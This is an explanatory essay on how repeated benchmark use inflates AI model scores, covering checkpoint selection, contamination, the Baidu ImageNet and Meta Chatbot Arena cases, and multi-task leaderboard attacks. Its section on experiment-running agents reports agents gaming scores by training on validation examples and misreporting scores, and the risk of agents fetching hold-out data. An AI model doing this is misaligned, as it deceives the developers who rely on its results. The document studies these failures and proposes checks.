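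The objection is weaker for choices made late in development. When a developer compares finished checkpoints and releases one, or averages two of them, the released model keeps the chance variation from that training run. Heineman and colleagues found that over the last 30 checkpoints of a billion-parameter model, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied within a range of 1.7 points. If those scores were spread symmetrically, the top checkpoint would score a little under a point above the average. Some of that gain might be real improvement, and any further training would remove part of the rest.

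Averaging reduces this kind of luck. Heineman and colleagues found that averaging results from several checkpoints made predictions from small models more reliable. The Olmo team averaged the weights of four checkpoints, taken 1,000 steps apart, to follow the progress of its 32-billion-parameter model. Models in the middle of training are also hard to judge because their scores depend heavily on the current learning rate. The team used the scores from its averaged checkpoints to monitor the run, so they count as queries but may have influenced few decisions.

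### A recipe that suits the test

A recipe can also fit the models trained with it to the style of a benchmark. For one dataset, the Olmo team started with the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, and generated 100 similar problems from each. In a short trial, this dataset raised the score on the MATH test by 13.2 points. This is not an adaptivity gap as defined here, because fresh problems from the same source would presumably show the same gain. But the score could mislead someone who takes it as a measure of general mathematical ability. In this case the score on GSM8K also rose, by 13.9 points, so the model had learned more than the style of MATH.

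Another dataset, made of Reddit discussions rewritten as multiple-choice questions, had a narrower effect. A model trained on it scored 58.8 on MMLU, compared with 55.6 for a model trained on web text alone. On questions that require a written answer, it scored 52.5 and the web-text model scored 53.4. The model may have become better at multiple-choice questions without knowing more. These are single trials, though, and the difference on written answers is small enough to be noise.

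The format of a model's answers can affect its score more than its knowledge does. In one trial, the team left special formatting markers from chat transcripts in the training data. The model then put the markers in its own answers, which the scoring program could no longer read, and the GSM8K score fell from 49 to 0. Replacing the markers with ordinary text brought the score back to 46. Fixing a problem like this is a legitimate way to raise a score, but the gain is not evidence that the model has become better at arithmetic.

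Choosing datasets by score can also bring in contamination. A dataset that contains test items will tend to do well in a trial scored on those items, so the developer is more likely to keep it. When Ettinger and colleagues searched their midtraining data, they found complete validation or test sets inside some existing collections. They removed the matches before the fifth round of mixtures, but the first and third rounds had included them. Some scores fell after the clean-up, but not all. The model did better on GSM8K with the cleaned data, even though that benchmark had leaked completely.

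For later training stages, the team used a procedure from Ai2's earlier model *Tulu 3* (2024). It removes training data that contains at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences. This catches copies but would miss a reworded problem.

### Choosing without the reported benchmarks

Developers can avoid much of this by using other measures to make decisions. The oldest is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Heineman and colleagues recommend such measures over accuracy for many benchmarks because they separate good models from bad ones with less noise.

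Whether a developer queries a benchmark when measuring loss depends on the text used. The bits per byte that guided Olmo's data mixtures were measured on the correct answers to benchmark questions, so each measurement was a query on those questions, even though nobody counted right and wrong answers. A developer who measures loss on ordinary text or private conversations learns nothing about which benchmark items a model gets right. The Olmo suite also includes a measure of this kind, based on how well a model predicts collections of chat conversations.

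Developers use private tests in the same way. The Olmo 3 team used its own informal questions to help choose the final checkpoint. When extending the length of text the model can handle, the team made its decisions with one public benchmark, RULER, and kept another, HELMET, for the final checkpoints. The two benchmarks partly overlap, so HELMET was not a fully independent test.

A frontier company could make all its decisions with internal tests of this sort and run the public benchmarks only once, before an announcement. The argument would then not apply to that company. Outsiders can't tell from the published scores whether a company does this.

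### Agents that run the experiments

Until recently, people had to design each experiment, which limited the number of queries. AI agents can now do this. In autoresearch, a popular design by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent edits a training program, runs it and keeps the change if the score improves. The agent may not edit the scoring file. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives five minutes on one graphics processor as an example time limit for each run. At that pace, a single agent makes 288 queries a day and reaches 10,000 in about five weeks.

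Larger experiments are slower. According to *AIRA_2* (2026), an agent that waits for each result can evaluate only about 1 to 20 candidates a day on compute-heavy tasks. But a company can run many agents in parallel, and they can share a log.

Such agents can consult their earlier results, unlike the forgetful analyst whose queries do little harm. In the loop described in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), an agent that runs out of memory restarts, reads the table of all earlier results and the code history, and continues. The researchers assembled their hold-out data only after the search had ended, so that the agent couldn't find the data. They also recommend restricting the agent's access to files and the internet, since it might otherwise download the hold-out data.

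The evidence on whether these loops overfit is mixed. In a variant of their experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the agent only whether each new model had beaten the best so far. With up to 50 queries per run, validation and hold-out accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points on the five classification tasks. On all eight datasets, the agent did at least as well on hold-out data as one that saw full scores. Developers might therefore lose little by adopting something like the Ladder, at least when choosing between quite different strategies. Fine adjustments to a data mixture may need more detailed feedback.

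*AIRA_2* is more pessimistic, arguing that using one validation set both to guide the search and to pick the final entry inevitably leads to overfitting as the search gets longer. It cites Toledo and colleagues, who tested agents on MLE-bench, a set of past machine-learning contests. The share of contests in which the agent won a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if the final entry had been picked by test score instead of validation score. But that difference overstates the harm from reuse, because picking by test score also benefits from luck on the test, and would win more medals even if the validation scores were noisy but unbiased. *AIRA_2* itself attributes part of the difference to agents gaming the scores they report.

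Gaming is a separate danger from luck. It occurs when an agent pursues a better score by means that its designer didn't intend, and *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as the main weakness that users of Karpathy's design have reported. Bertran and colleagues provoked gaming in the runs where agents could see the validation examples, and for several tasks they made it easier by using smaller or deliberately mislabelled data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 per cent better than the hold-out result. The agents had often trained on the validation examples, so this was contamination rather than the slow accumulation of lucky choices.

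The same experiment suggests a check that developers could run on their own recipes. A fresh agent, given a summary of at most 128 tokens and no validation data, tried to reproduce the result at each checkpoint. It failed at all 38 of those checkpoints and at 6 of the other 64. The check catches gross exploitation well, but it would miss a recipe whose score on a few hundred items is inflated by one point.

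## Two companies that submitted many times: Baidu and Meta

Outsiders can't count the evaluations a company runs on its own computers, but they can sometimes count its submissions to a test that somebody else runs. In 2014 and 2015, a team at the Chinese search company Baidu sent at least 200 sets of predictions to the ImageNet server. In early 2025, by one group's count, Meta entered 27 unreleased models in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers.

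### Baidu and the ImageNet server

ImageNet's organisers kept the labels of the 100,000 official test images private. Teams could upload predictions to a server for scoring at most twice a week. On 19 May 2015, the organisers told participants that one group had evaded this limit by creating several accounts (ImageNet, 2015). In a longer notice on 2 June, they named Baidu (ImageNet, 2015). Its team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March.

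At two submissions a week, the team could have made about 48 in that time. dswalter's *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* quotes the team's defence that the limit applied to each of its paper's five authors, which would have allowed about 260. dswalter points out that this interpretation would favour large teams, and no other team seems to have shared it. Baidu's team submitted more often than all the others combined.

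The organisers said extra submissions can help a team in two ways. It can submit many slightly different systems and keep the one that happens to score highest, which the organisers called "a small but potentially significant advantage". It can also use the test results to decide which methods to develop further.

Baidu's paper, *Deep Image*, reported an error rate of 4.58 per cent, against 4.82 for Google and 4.94 for Microsoft. A system makes an error if the right label is not among its five best guesses. On 100,000 images, such a rate has a standard error of about 0.066 points. If the 200 submissions had been equally good, with independent mistakes, the best would have looked about 0.18 points better than it was. Baidu led Google by 0.24 points, or 240 images, so keeping the best of many results could explain up to three quarters of the lead.

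The real figure was probably lower. The team submitted systems over five and a half months, and the early ones were presumably too weak to compete with the final one. The best of 40 equally good systems would gain only 0.14 points. Baidu's systems must also have shared many mistakes. If they were as closely correlated as the 66 ImageNet models whose similarity researchers later measured, the best of 200 would gain about 0.12 points. Google and Microsoft could also have picked the best of several permitted submissions, which would cancel part of Baidu's advantage.

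By this measure, breaking the rule hardly helped. If all the submissions were equally good and independent, the 48 permitted ones would have inflated the highest score by about 0.15 points, and the other 152 would have added only about 0.03. A weekly limit does little to prevent this inflation when a team keeps its highest score, because most of it comes from the first few dozen tries.

The team could have gained more by using the scores to guide development. Suppose it worked in 20 rounds of ten variants, each round starting from the winner of the last, and each variant changed the outcome on a random 1 per cent of the images without making the system better or worse. The final score would be about 0.4 points too good, which is more than Baidu's whole lead over Google. This is pessimistic, because some of the team's changes must have been real improvements. The public record doesn't show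 how the team used its scores, so nobody can say how much of the lead was real.

The organisers said Baidu's results were not directly comparable with those of other teams and asked Baidu not to submit for 12 months. They also worried that any new Baidu entry built on the old ones would inherit choices made with the help of test scores.

Baidu apologised for what it called a mistake and held an internal inquiry. According to AIwire (2015), the inquiry found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit, and the company dismissed Ren Wu, the scientist who had signed the apology. Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015) quotes a competitor, Matthew Zeiler of Clarifai, who called the affair "pretty bad". He added that such conduct was exactly why the test set sat on a separate server with limited access.

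But the limit applied only to the official test set. Nobody counted evaluations on ImageNet's downloadable validation images, so although Baidu queried the test set far more than its rivals did, we can't tell whether such heavy use was rare on ImageNet as a whole.

### How Chatbot Arena scores a model

Chatbot Arena opened in May 2023 as a project of university researchers, and its operators have since renamed it LMArena and then Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rate players in sports and games. If one model's score is *d* points higher than another's, its estimated chance of winning a vote between them is

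1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 10 points means winning about 51 per cent of the votes, and a lead of 100 points about 64 per cent. Against evenly matched opponents, a score based on *n* votes has a standard error of about 347/√*n* points, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

Unlike ImageNet, the site has no fixed test set, because visitors keep bringing new prompts. Selection can still inflate a score if a company tests several variants and releases the one that did best in the votes. The site makes this possible by letting companies enter unreleased models under code names. The operators give the company the results privately, and only publicly available models appear on the leaderboard. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports over 300 such tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

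### Counting Meta's variants

The best-known criticism of this practice is *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which Singh, Nan and colleagues published in April 2025 and later presented at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Several of them work for Cohere, a Canadian company whose models compete on the leaderboard. They started investigating after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles. When they asked the operators why, they learned that some companies were testing several variants in private.

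From January to March 2025, the researchers ran a script that entered about 150 battles a day, 5,864 in total, and asked the models who they were. The site discards votes when a model reveals its identity, so the script should not have disturbed the ranking. On the main leaderboard, they found 27 private models that identified themselves as Meta's, ten as Google's and seven as Amazon's. A shorter search of a separate leaderboard for models that read images found 16 more from Meta, bringing its total to 43. They found no private models from a university.

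Some of the 27 models might not have been Meta's, because language models are often wrong about who made them and other companies build on Meta's freely available Llama models. Seven of the 27 were attributed to Meta on the basis of four answers or fewer. The count could also be too low, because another 14 private models never identified their makers. Cohere's summary of the work, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), places all 27 in a single month, although the scraped battles show that at least two were already on the site in February. The operators did not dispute the number in their reply.

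These numbers are small compared with the thousands of checkpoints and ablations in the argument about frontier developers. But Meta may have chosen these 27 models after scoring many more internally.

### Testing the same model twice

Singh and colleagues also tried the practice themselves in March 2025, entering two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model that processes images, without telling the operators that the copies were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

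LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that this is statistical noise, since the confidence intervals overlap. That's correct. The intervals extend about 20 points either way, and with intervals that wide, the scores of two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time.

The noise does not refute the experiment, because a company that picks the higher of two scores is exploiting noise. The best estimate for both copies is about 1060, so a company that published 1069 would have gained about eight or nine points from luck. The width of the intervals suggests that each copy had received only about 1,000 votes. With 3,000 votes each, picking the higher-scoring copy would typically gain less than four points.

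In a second trial, they entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had looked strong in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. If they compared only these two versions, luck alone would produce a gap that large about 3 per cent of the time. Voters therefore probably preferred the higher-scoring version, but the intervals on the two scores are too wide to show by how much.

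### What could 27 variants gain?

Singh and colleagues used simulations to estimate the effect of testing more variants. Their paper gives the gain as about 100 points for ten variants in one summary line, but as about 50 points for 20 variants in the detailed account and the appendix. The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier version. To gain 100 points from the best of ten, a company would need variants whose scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points, which is implausible for finalists from one project.

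In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena pointed out that the original simulation drew numbers from a bell curve centred on 1200 and plotted the highest, rather than simulating battles. The gain therefore depended entirely on how wide a curve the researchers had chosen. LMArena used data from the site to run its own simulation, in which a company submits the same model many times. It reported that after 50 submissions with 3,000 votes each, the best score was only about 11 points too high.

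In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues simulate battles and treat identical and different variants separately. For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, they get 17.7 points from luck alone. Their formula uses an approximation that overestimates the maximum of a small group, and with the exact value it gives about 14. The two sides therefore differ by only a few points on the effect of luck.

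Singh and colleagues disagree with the operators about the rest of the gain. The figure of 50 points for 20 variants assumes that the variants truly differ in how much voters like them, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Singh and colleagues count the best variant's whole lead as bias and stress that this bias would remain even after unlimited votes. The operators do not consider a difference that would remain after unlimited votes to be bias, because the released model really is the one that voters prefer.

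The table uses the formula for selection among models of unequal quality to divide the winner's lead into these two parts, for 27 variants with 3,000 votes each. The lead is how far the winner's score is expected to exceed the true score of the average variant.

| Standard deviation of true scores | Winner's lead | Real preference | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 | 7 |
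| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

In the bottom row, which uses Singh and colleagues' assumption, nine tenths of the lead is real. When the variants differ more, a company gains more by testing them, and selection inflation makes up a smaller share of that gain. The 20-point spread is a guess, though it doesn't look too large compared with the 38 points between the two larger Aya models.

So the operators are right that calling the whole lead bias overstates the problem, but Singh and colleagues are also right that the practice changes the ranking. In another of their simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one because its maker tests several variants while the rival submits only one. If most of the lead is real, voters prefer the weaker family's winner to the rival's only entry. But the rival might have had an even better variant that it never got to test, so the ranking is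 weak evidence of which company makes better models in general.

Even luck could change a model's rank when a rival's score was close. Four models fell within 17 points around the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, so 13 points would have moved a model up about three places and 4 points about one. The operators reply that such luck doesn't last, because a released model keeps receiving new votes.

New votes reduce the luck in the winner's score, but only gradually if the old votes stay in the calculation. Suppose the score was 13 points too high after 3,000 votes. After 2,000 fresh votes, two fifths of the model's votes would be free of selection, and the excess would fall to about 8 points. It would take about 16,000 fresh votes to bring it below 2. If the operators dropped the old votes at release, the excess would disappear at once, though the new score would be noisier at first. A company announces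 its ranking on the day it launches a model, when there are few or no fresh votes to correct the score.

### Who could test, and how much

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues believe that only some companies knew they could test several variants at once. LMArena replied that any developer could submit as many as the site had room for, and that the rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It said that large companies test more models because they build more. It also said that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

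However, part of Cohere's total came from this investigation. Singh and colleagues submitted four private variants to the main leaderboard as an experiment, and Cohere had never submitted any before. The operators also promised to state explicitly in a future version of the rules that every company may test several variants, which suggests the earlier rules were unclear about this.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes widely read notes on language models, thought the operators' first public answers had missed the main point (*Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, 2025). They had stressed that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. This prevents a company from advertising one variant's score while selling another, but the company can still release whichever variant scored highest. Willison asked for a footnote beside each top model showing how many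 variants the company had tested and how they had scored.

Such a footnote would let readers estimate the luck for themselves and judge how hard the company had worked to please the site's voters.

### Pleasing the voters

A model can do well on the site for reasons that would not help it elsewhere. The score of a winning variant has three parts:

winner's score = general quality + fit to the site's voters and prompts + luck in the votes

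New votes from the same site gradually remove the effect of luck on a model's score, but not the effect of fitting the voters' taste. Like a recipe that suits a benchmark's style, that fit is not part of the adaptivity gap, but it can mislead someone who uses the ranking to choose a model for office work or programming.

Private testing helps a company improve this fit because the operators share conversation data with the companies whose models took part, which shows them what visitors ask. When Cohere ran three private variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. Old prompts are useful because some recur. Of the prompts Cohere received from the site in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January.

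Singh and colleagues estimated how much such data might help. They trained three copies of a model with 7 billion parameters for the same number of steps, replacing none, 30 per cent or 70 per cent of the general training examples with examples from the site. They tested the copies on MMLU and on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site that uses another language model as judge.

| Share of training data from the site | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | MMLU |
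|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score fell slightly. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of prompts and no human judges, so the result doesn't measure votes on the site. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings agree closely with the site's. But that agreement was measured across a broad range of models, and it might be weaker for a model trained specifically on the site's data. The NeurIPS version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* therefore describes the gain as one on ArenaHard.

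The experiment shows that examples from the site teach a model something that doesn't raise its MMLU score. This might be a narrow knack for pleasing voters or a useful conversational skill that a multiple-choice exam can't measure, and MMLU scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

### The Maverick that nobody could download

Meta's entry is a clearer example of a model fitted to the voters' tastes. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised the Arena score of a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download. The downloadable Maverick lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled style, and it entered the leaderboard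 in 32nd place when the operators added it.

In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), the operators said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental model for human preference. They added that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". They also published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles so that people could judge the answers.

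Luck can't explain a fall from second to 32nd, because by the earlier estimate, picking the best of 27 equally good variants would have gained Meta only about 13 points. Either the two versions differed in real ability, or the experimental one suited the voters much better. The change in style suggests that suiting the voters accounted for much of the difference. It isn't known whether private testing led Meta to that style, and a company could have guessed without testing that voters like cheerful, detailed answers.

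The score also belonged to a model the public couldn't get. This would have misled people even if Meta had tested only one variant and voters had judged it on general quality alone.

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later confirmed part of the story when he told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* also quotes him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. He did not say how many variants the team tried or how much their scores rose, so his remarks are not independent evidence for the count of 27.

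It does suggest that Meta picked among variants for more than one website. Choosing a single model by its average over many benchmarks limits how much luck affects each score, but reporting a different variant on each benchmark removes that limit. The published results may also show a combination of strengths that no single model has, even if each score is accurate for the variant that earned it.

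### Changes to the rules

After the operators replied, Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab and worked on the study, told BetaKit in *Cohere Labs head calls "unreliable" AI leaderboard rankings a "crisis"* that she hoped for "a more substantial conversation" and for changes to the site. Singh and colleagues changed their simulation in response to the operators' objections, but their NeurIPS slides still listed private testing and handpicking scores as their first finding and still included the trial with identical models.

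The operators made some changes quickly. Under the rules that LMArena (2025) issued on 27 May, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would count as provisional until that model had collected 2,000 fresh votes. They also promised to publish all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July, so that anyone could recalculate the scores.

A threshold of ten was generous, because the best of ten equally good variants with 3,000 votes each would still score about 10 points too high, only 3 points less than the best of 27. LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025) records a stricter rule from 18 September. Any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released now carries a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes, however many variants the developer tried.

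A later rule addresses what happened with Maverick. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, sometimes allows developers to announce an Arena score shortly before a model is generally available, but requires them to confirm in writing that they will release the identical model. If the released model differs, the operators remove it from the leaderboard until they have tested it again.

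The table compares Cohere's five proposals with these rules and with the current ones in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Proposal in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants, with no withdrawals | Not adopted; developers still get these results privately and can withdraw unreleased models |
| Cap private variants, for example at three per company | Not adopted; the only limit is the site's capacity |
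| Remove the weakest 30 per cent of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models alike | Not adopted; the operators keep their discretion |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Not adopted; sampling of public models is "typically uniform", with adjustments |
| List all models removed from battles | Adopted in June 2025 |

The last three proposals respond to other complaints in the study. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, though the operators had listed only 47 as retired. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data. These imbalances can distort the ranking and help large companies fit their models to the site, but they are separate from the problem of picking the luckiest variant. More battles actually reduce that problem, because they make each variant's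 score less noisy.

The operators have therefore done more to limit the effect of luck than to improve disclosure. The current rules require at least 1,000 votes before a model's score counts as stable. If a company tested 27 equally good variants with 1,000 votes each, the top scorer would look about 22 points better than it was, and it would carry a preliminary tag to show that its score might change. But the tag is the same whether a company tested one variant or 27, and it disappears once enough fresh votes are in. The leaderboard still doesn't show how many variants a company tried before choosing the one listed.

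## Watching many scores at once

ImageNet gave each model one headline score, but developers of language models look at many. Google released Gemini 3 with a table of nineteen benchmarks, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects benchmark results. Ai2 scored its Olmo models on 43 tasks during development. With so many scores, one model may lead in mathematics and another in coding, so which model is the best so far depends on how much each score counts.

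This matters because the Ladder and the habit of reacting only to clear records both protect a test set by keeping records rare. Allouah and Duchi worked out what happens to that protection when a model can set a record in many ways.

### A record under some weighting

Their "weighted leaderboard" has *d* criteria, such as the error rates on *d* tasks, each between 0 and 1. A weighting gives every criterion a share, and the shares add up to 1. A model's score is the weighted average of its error rates, so lower is better. In each round, a developer submits a model and a user requests a weighting. The leaderboard returns a single estimate of the best true score under that weighting among all the models submitted so far. Both the developer and the user may base their choices on earlier estimates. The leaderboard is valid if, with high probability, all its estimates are within a chosen margin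 of the truth.

Allouah and Duchi give an example with two criteria and three models, here called A, B and C and submitted in that order:

| Model | Error on task 1 | Error on task 2 | Score with equal weights | Score on task 2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, B beats A by 0.1 and C beats neither. A leaderboard that always used equal weights would still show 0.4 after C was submitted, and the developer would learn only that C had not set a record. But C leads by 0.3 on task 2, so if a user asks about that task alone, the leaderboard has to publish C's score.

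Every published score carries some information about the hidden items, because it combines the model's true score with its luck on those items. A developer with a good estimate of the true score can estimate the luck, then build later models from the lucky ones. With a single score, few models provide this information, because few set a record. The next table shows how many of 10,000 equally good models, submitted in random order, would have no earlier model ahead of them on every task, if their luck on each task were independent.

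| Number of tasks | Models unbeaten on arrival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 49 |
| 3 | 165 |
| 5 | 900 |
| 10 | 6,100 |

Some of these models would not lead under any weighting of the tasks. But a leaderboard that published the task scores of every unbeaten model would still include theirs, and with ten tasks, most submissions are unbeaten.

### The price in test items

Let *n*\* be the smallest number of test items that makes a valid leaderboard possible for *k* submissions and any weighting. For a fixed, small error margin and chance of failure, Allouah and Duchi prove that

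*n*\* = Θ(log *k*) if the number of criteria *d* is fixed

*n*\* = Θ(√*k*) if *d* is at least *C* log *k*

Here Θ means "grows in proportion to", and *C* is a constant. With a fixed number of criteria, the test set only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of submissions, *k*, as it would if nobody reacted to the scores. Once there are about log *k* criteria, it must grow with the square root of *k*. Between these two cases, the required size rises exponentially with the number of criteria. From 100 submissions to a million, log *k* triples, while √*k* increases a hundredfold.

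The amount of hidden data needed to accurately answer *k* adaptive questions of any kind also grows with the square root of *k*. With enough criteria, reporting only the best score therefore takes as much data as reporting every score, and the Ladder loses its advantage.

Such a small number of criteria is enough because it allows so many records. Allouah and Duchi use the term "frontier capacity" for the longest possible run of models in which each new one takes the lead by a given margin under some weighting of the criteria. With one criterion and a margin of one percentage point, the capacity is 101, because the error rate can fall by a full point at most 100 times after the first model. If users may ask about only one task at a time, the capacity for 43 tasks is 4,301. If they may mix tasks in any proportions, the capacity grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

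The proof uses such a run of models to extract answers about the hidden items. Each model's error rate depends slightly on the answer to a question about those items, but not enough for the model to lose its lead. The leaderboard must report the leading score, and the developer reads the answer from it. Reporting only the winner, without scores, doesn't restore the logarithmic rate, because a series of well-chosen contests can narrow down the same answer. Fixing all the weightings in advance doesn't restore it either.

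In the theorem, the range of weightings matters, not the number of tasks. A company that chose one average in advance and based every decision on it would be in the single-score case, even with 43 tasks. Ai2 tracked an average over its development suite, but also looked at individual scores such as MATH and GSM8K when it judged mathematics datasets. A public leaderboard could fare worse than a company in this respect, because thousands of users with different needs may ask for more weightings than one firm with settled priorities.

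### Attacks on four benchmarks

The theorem describes a worst case, so Allouah and Duchi also attacked saved results from four real test collections. HELM Capabilities and HELM Lite are Stanford suites, LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard covers models that anyone can download. The attacker submitted many random combinations of two existing models, then merged those that received favourable feedback into one final entry. It made 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the others.

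The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the attacker saw a submission's overall score only when it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task and better on at least one. They ran 250 trials on each benchmark, randomly splitting the items each time into a reused part and a held-out part about twice as large.

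| Benchmark | Tasks | Reused items | Gap, task scores (points) | Gap, overall score (points) | False winners, task scores | False winners, overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
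| Average | | | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

The gap is the largest difference, at any stage of a trial, between the best score published so far and the best score so far on the held-out items. The table gives the 90th percentile of the gap, so nine in ten trials had a gap of that size or smaller. A false winner is a final entry that beat all the genuine models on the reused items but not on the held-out ones.

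On HELM Capabilities, the attacker saw the task scores of about 1,018 random combinations per trial, compared with about two record scores under the stricter feedback. The extra information improved the final entry's average rank on the reused items from 3.2 to 1.3. Its average rank on the held-out items was 5.7 with both kinds of feedback, so everything the attacker gained from seeing task scores was luck on the reused items.

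The averages exaggerate the contrast somewhat. On HELM Lite, only two random combinations in 250 trials set an overall record, so the attacker had almost no records to combine. Without that benchmark, the false-winner rates would average 94 per cent with task scores and 64 per cent with overall scores. On the other three benchmarks, overall scores alone produced a false winner in more than half the trials. With about two records to combine, the attacker was doing little more than picking the luckiest of thousands of entries. The two-point gap on HELM Lite must also be mostly ordinary sampling differences between the reused and held-out items, and the other gaps presumably include some too.

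Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development runs into this weakness. Their attacker deliberately combined lucky scores, using a pair of models selected because they made different mistakes. A developer who changes a data mixture has other reasons to expect an improvement besides a few lucky scores. But the attacker used the feedback only in its last submission, whereas developers react to scores for months. To settle the question, they say, researchers would have to record which score comparisons developers act on when they build their next models, then test on new data whether the improvements hold up. They add that similarity between models, or structure in how people use feedback, may protect multi-task benchmarks as it seems to protect simpler ones, but nobody has measured these effects across different weightings.

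### The Frontier Ladder

Allouah and Duchi also propose a defence, the Frontier Ladder. "Frontier" here has nothing to do with frontier developers. It means the set of models that no other model beats on every criterion. The rule extends Blum and Hardt's Ladder to many weightings:

1. Score the new model on every task, using the hidden items.
2. Find the weighting under which it improves most on the models kept so far.
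3. If that improvement clearly exceeds a threshold, add a little random noise to the model's task scores and keep them.
4. Otherwise, discard them.
5. Answer every request from the kept scores alone.

The second step has to consider all weightings, not just the one a user requested. If C arrived while a user was asking about task 1, it would look useless, and a leaderboard that discarded it would give a wrong answer when somebody later asked about task 2. The rule can still discard some models on the frontier. Once A and C are in, a model with an error of 0.55 on both tasks is unbeaten in the sense above, but under every weighting either A or C does better. The leaderboard also adds noise when it compares an improvement with the threshold. The noise keeps the answers from depending too closely on particular test items. Hardt's randomised Ladder uses the same idea for a single score.

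The Frontier Ladder matters more as theory than as a tool for present benchmarks. The test data it needs grows with the square root of the number of models it might keep. With five criteria, an allowed error of five points and 10,000 submissions, the known upper limit on that number is far above 10,000, so it does not reduce the data needed. The formula in the guarantee calls for more than 40,000 items per task, while the reused part of HELM Capabilities had 1,064 items across all five tasks. Allouah and Duchi themselves ask whether simpler rules could work at realistic sizes.

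They tried one simplification on the four benchmarks, requiring a minimum improvement without adding noise. On HELM Capabilities, a half-point margin reduced the false-winner rate from 93.2 to 66.8 per cent when the attacker saw task scores, and from 56.0 to 8.4 per cent when it saw overall scores. Larger margins reduced the rates further. But on three of the benchmarks, very large margins made the published scores less accurate, because the leaderboard withheld real improvements as well as lucky ones.

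### How many different things the benchmarks measure

Nineteen benchmarks may provide far fewer than nineteen separate criteria. If they all ranked models in the same order, a model that set a record on one would set a record on all of them, and the extra scores would add no new ways to lead. Models that do well on one benchmark do tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The correlation was nearly as high for benchmarks of different kinds (0.68) as for those of the same kind (0.79). *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compared 60 models on 44 tasks and also found that a few shared factors explain most of the differences in performance.

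Wang (2026), in *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, summarises such overlap as an effective number of dimensions. For *m* benchmarks with correlations *r* between them, it equals

*m*² / (the sum of *r*² over all *m*² pairs, counting each benchmark's correlation of 1 with itself)

This gives *m* when the benchmarks are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. If every pair among nineteen benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, the effective number of benchmarks would be 1.8.

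Even when the effective number of dimensions is small, different weightings of the scores can put different models first. Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, estimate that the six scores on the Open LLM Leaderboard amount to 1.7 dimensions, based on 4,576 models. When they drew 10,000 random weightings of the six, the top model changed in 38 per cent of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. The model that led under equal weights ranked only 441st on MATH.

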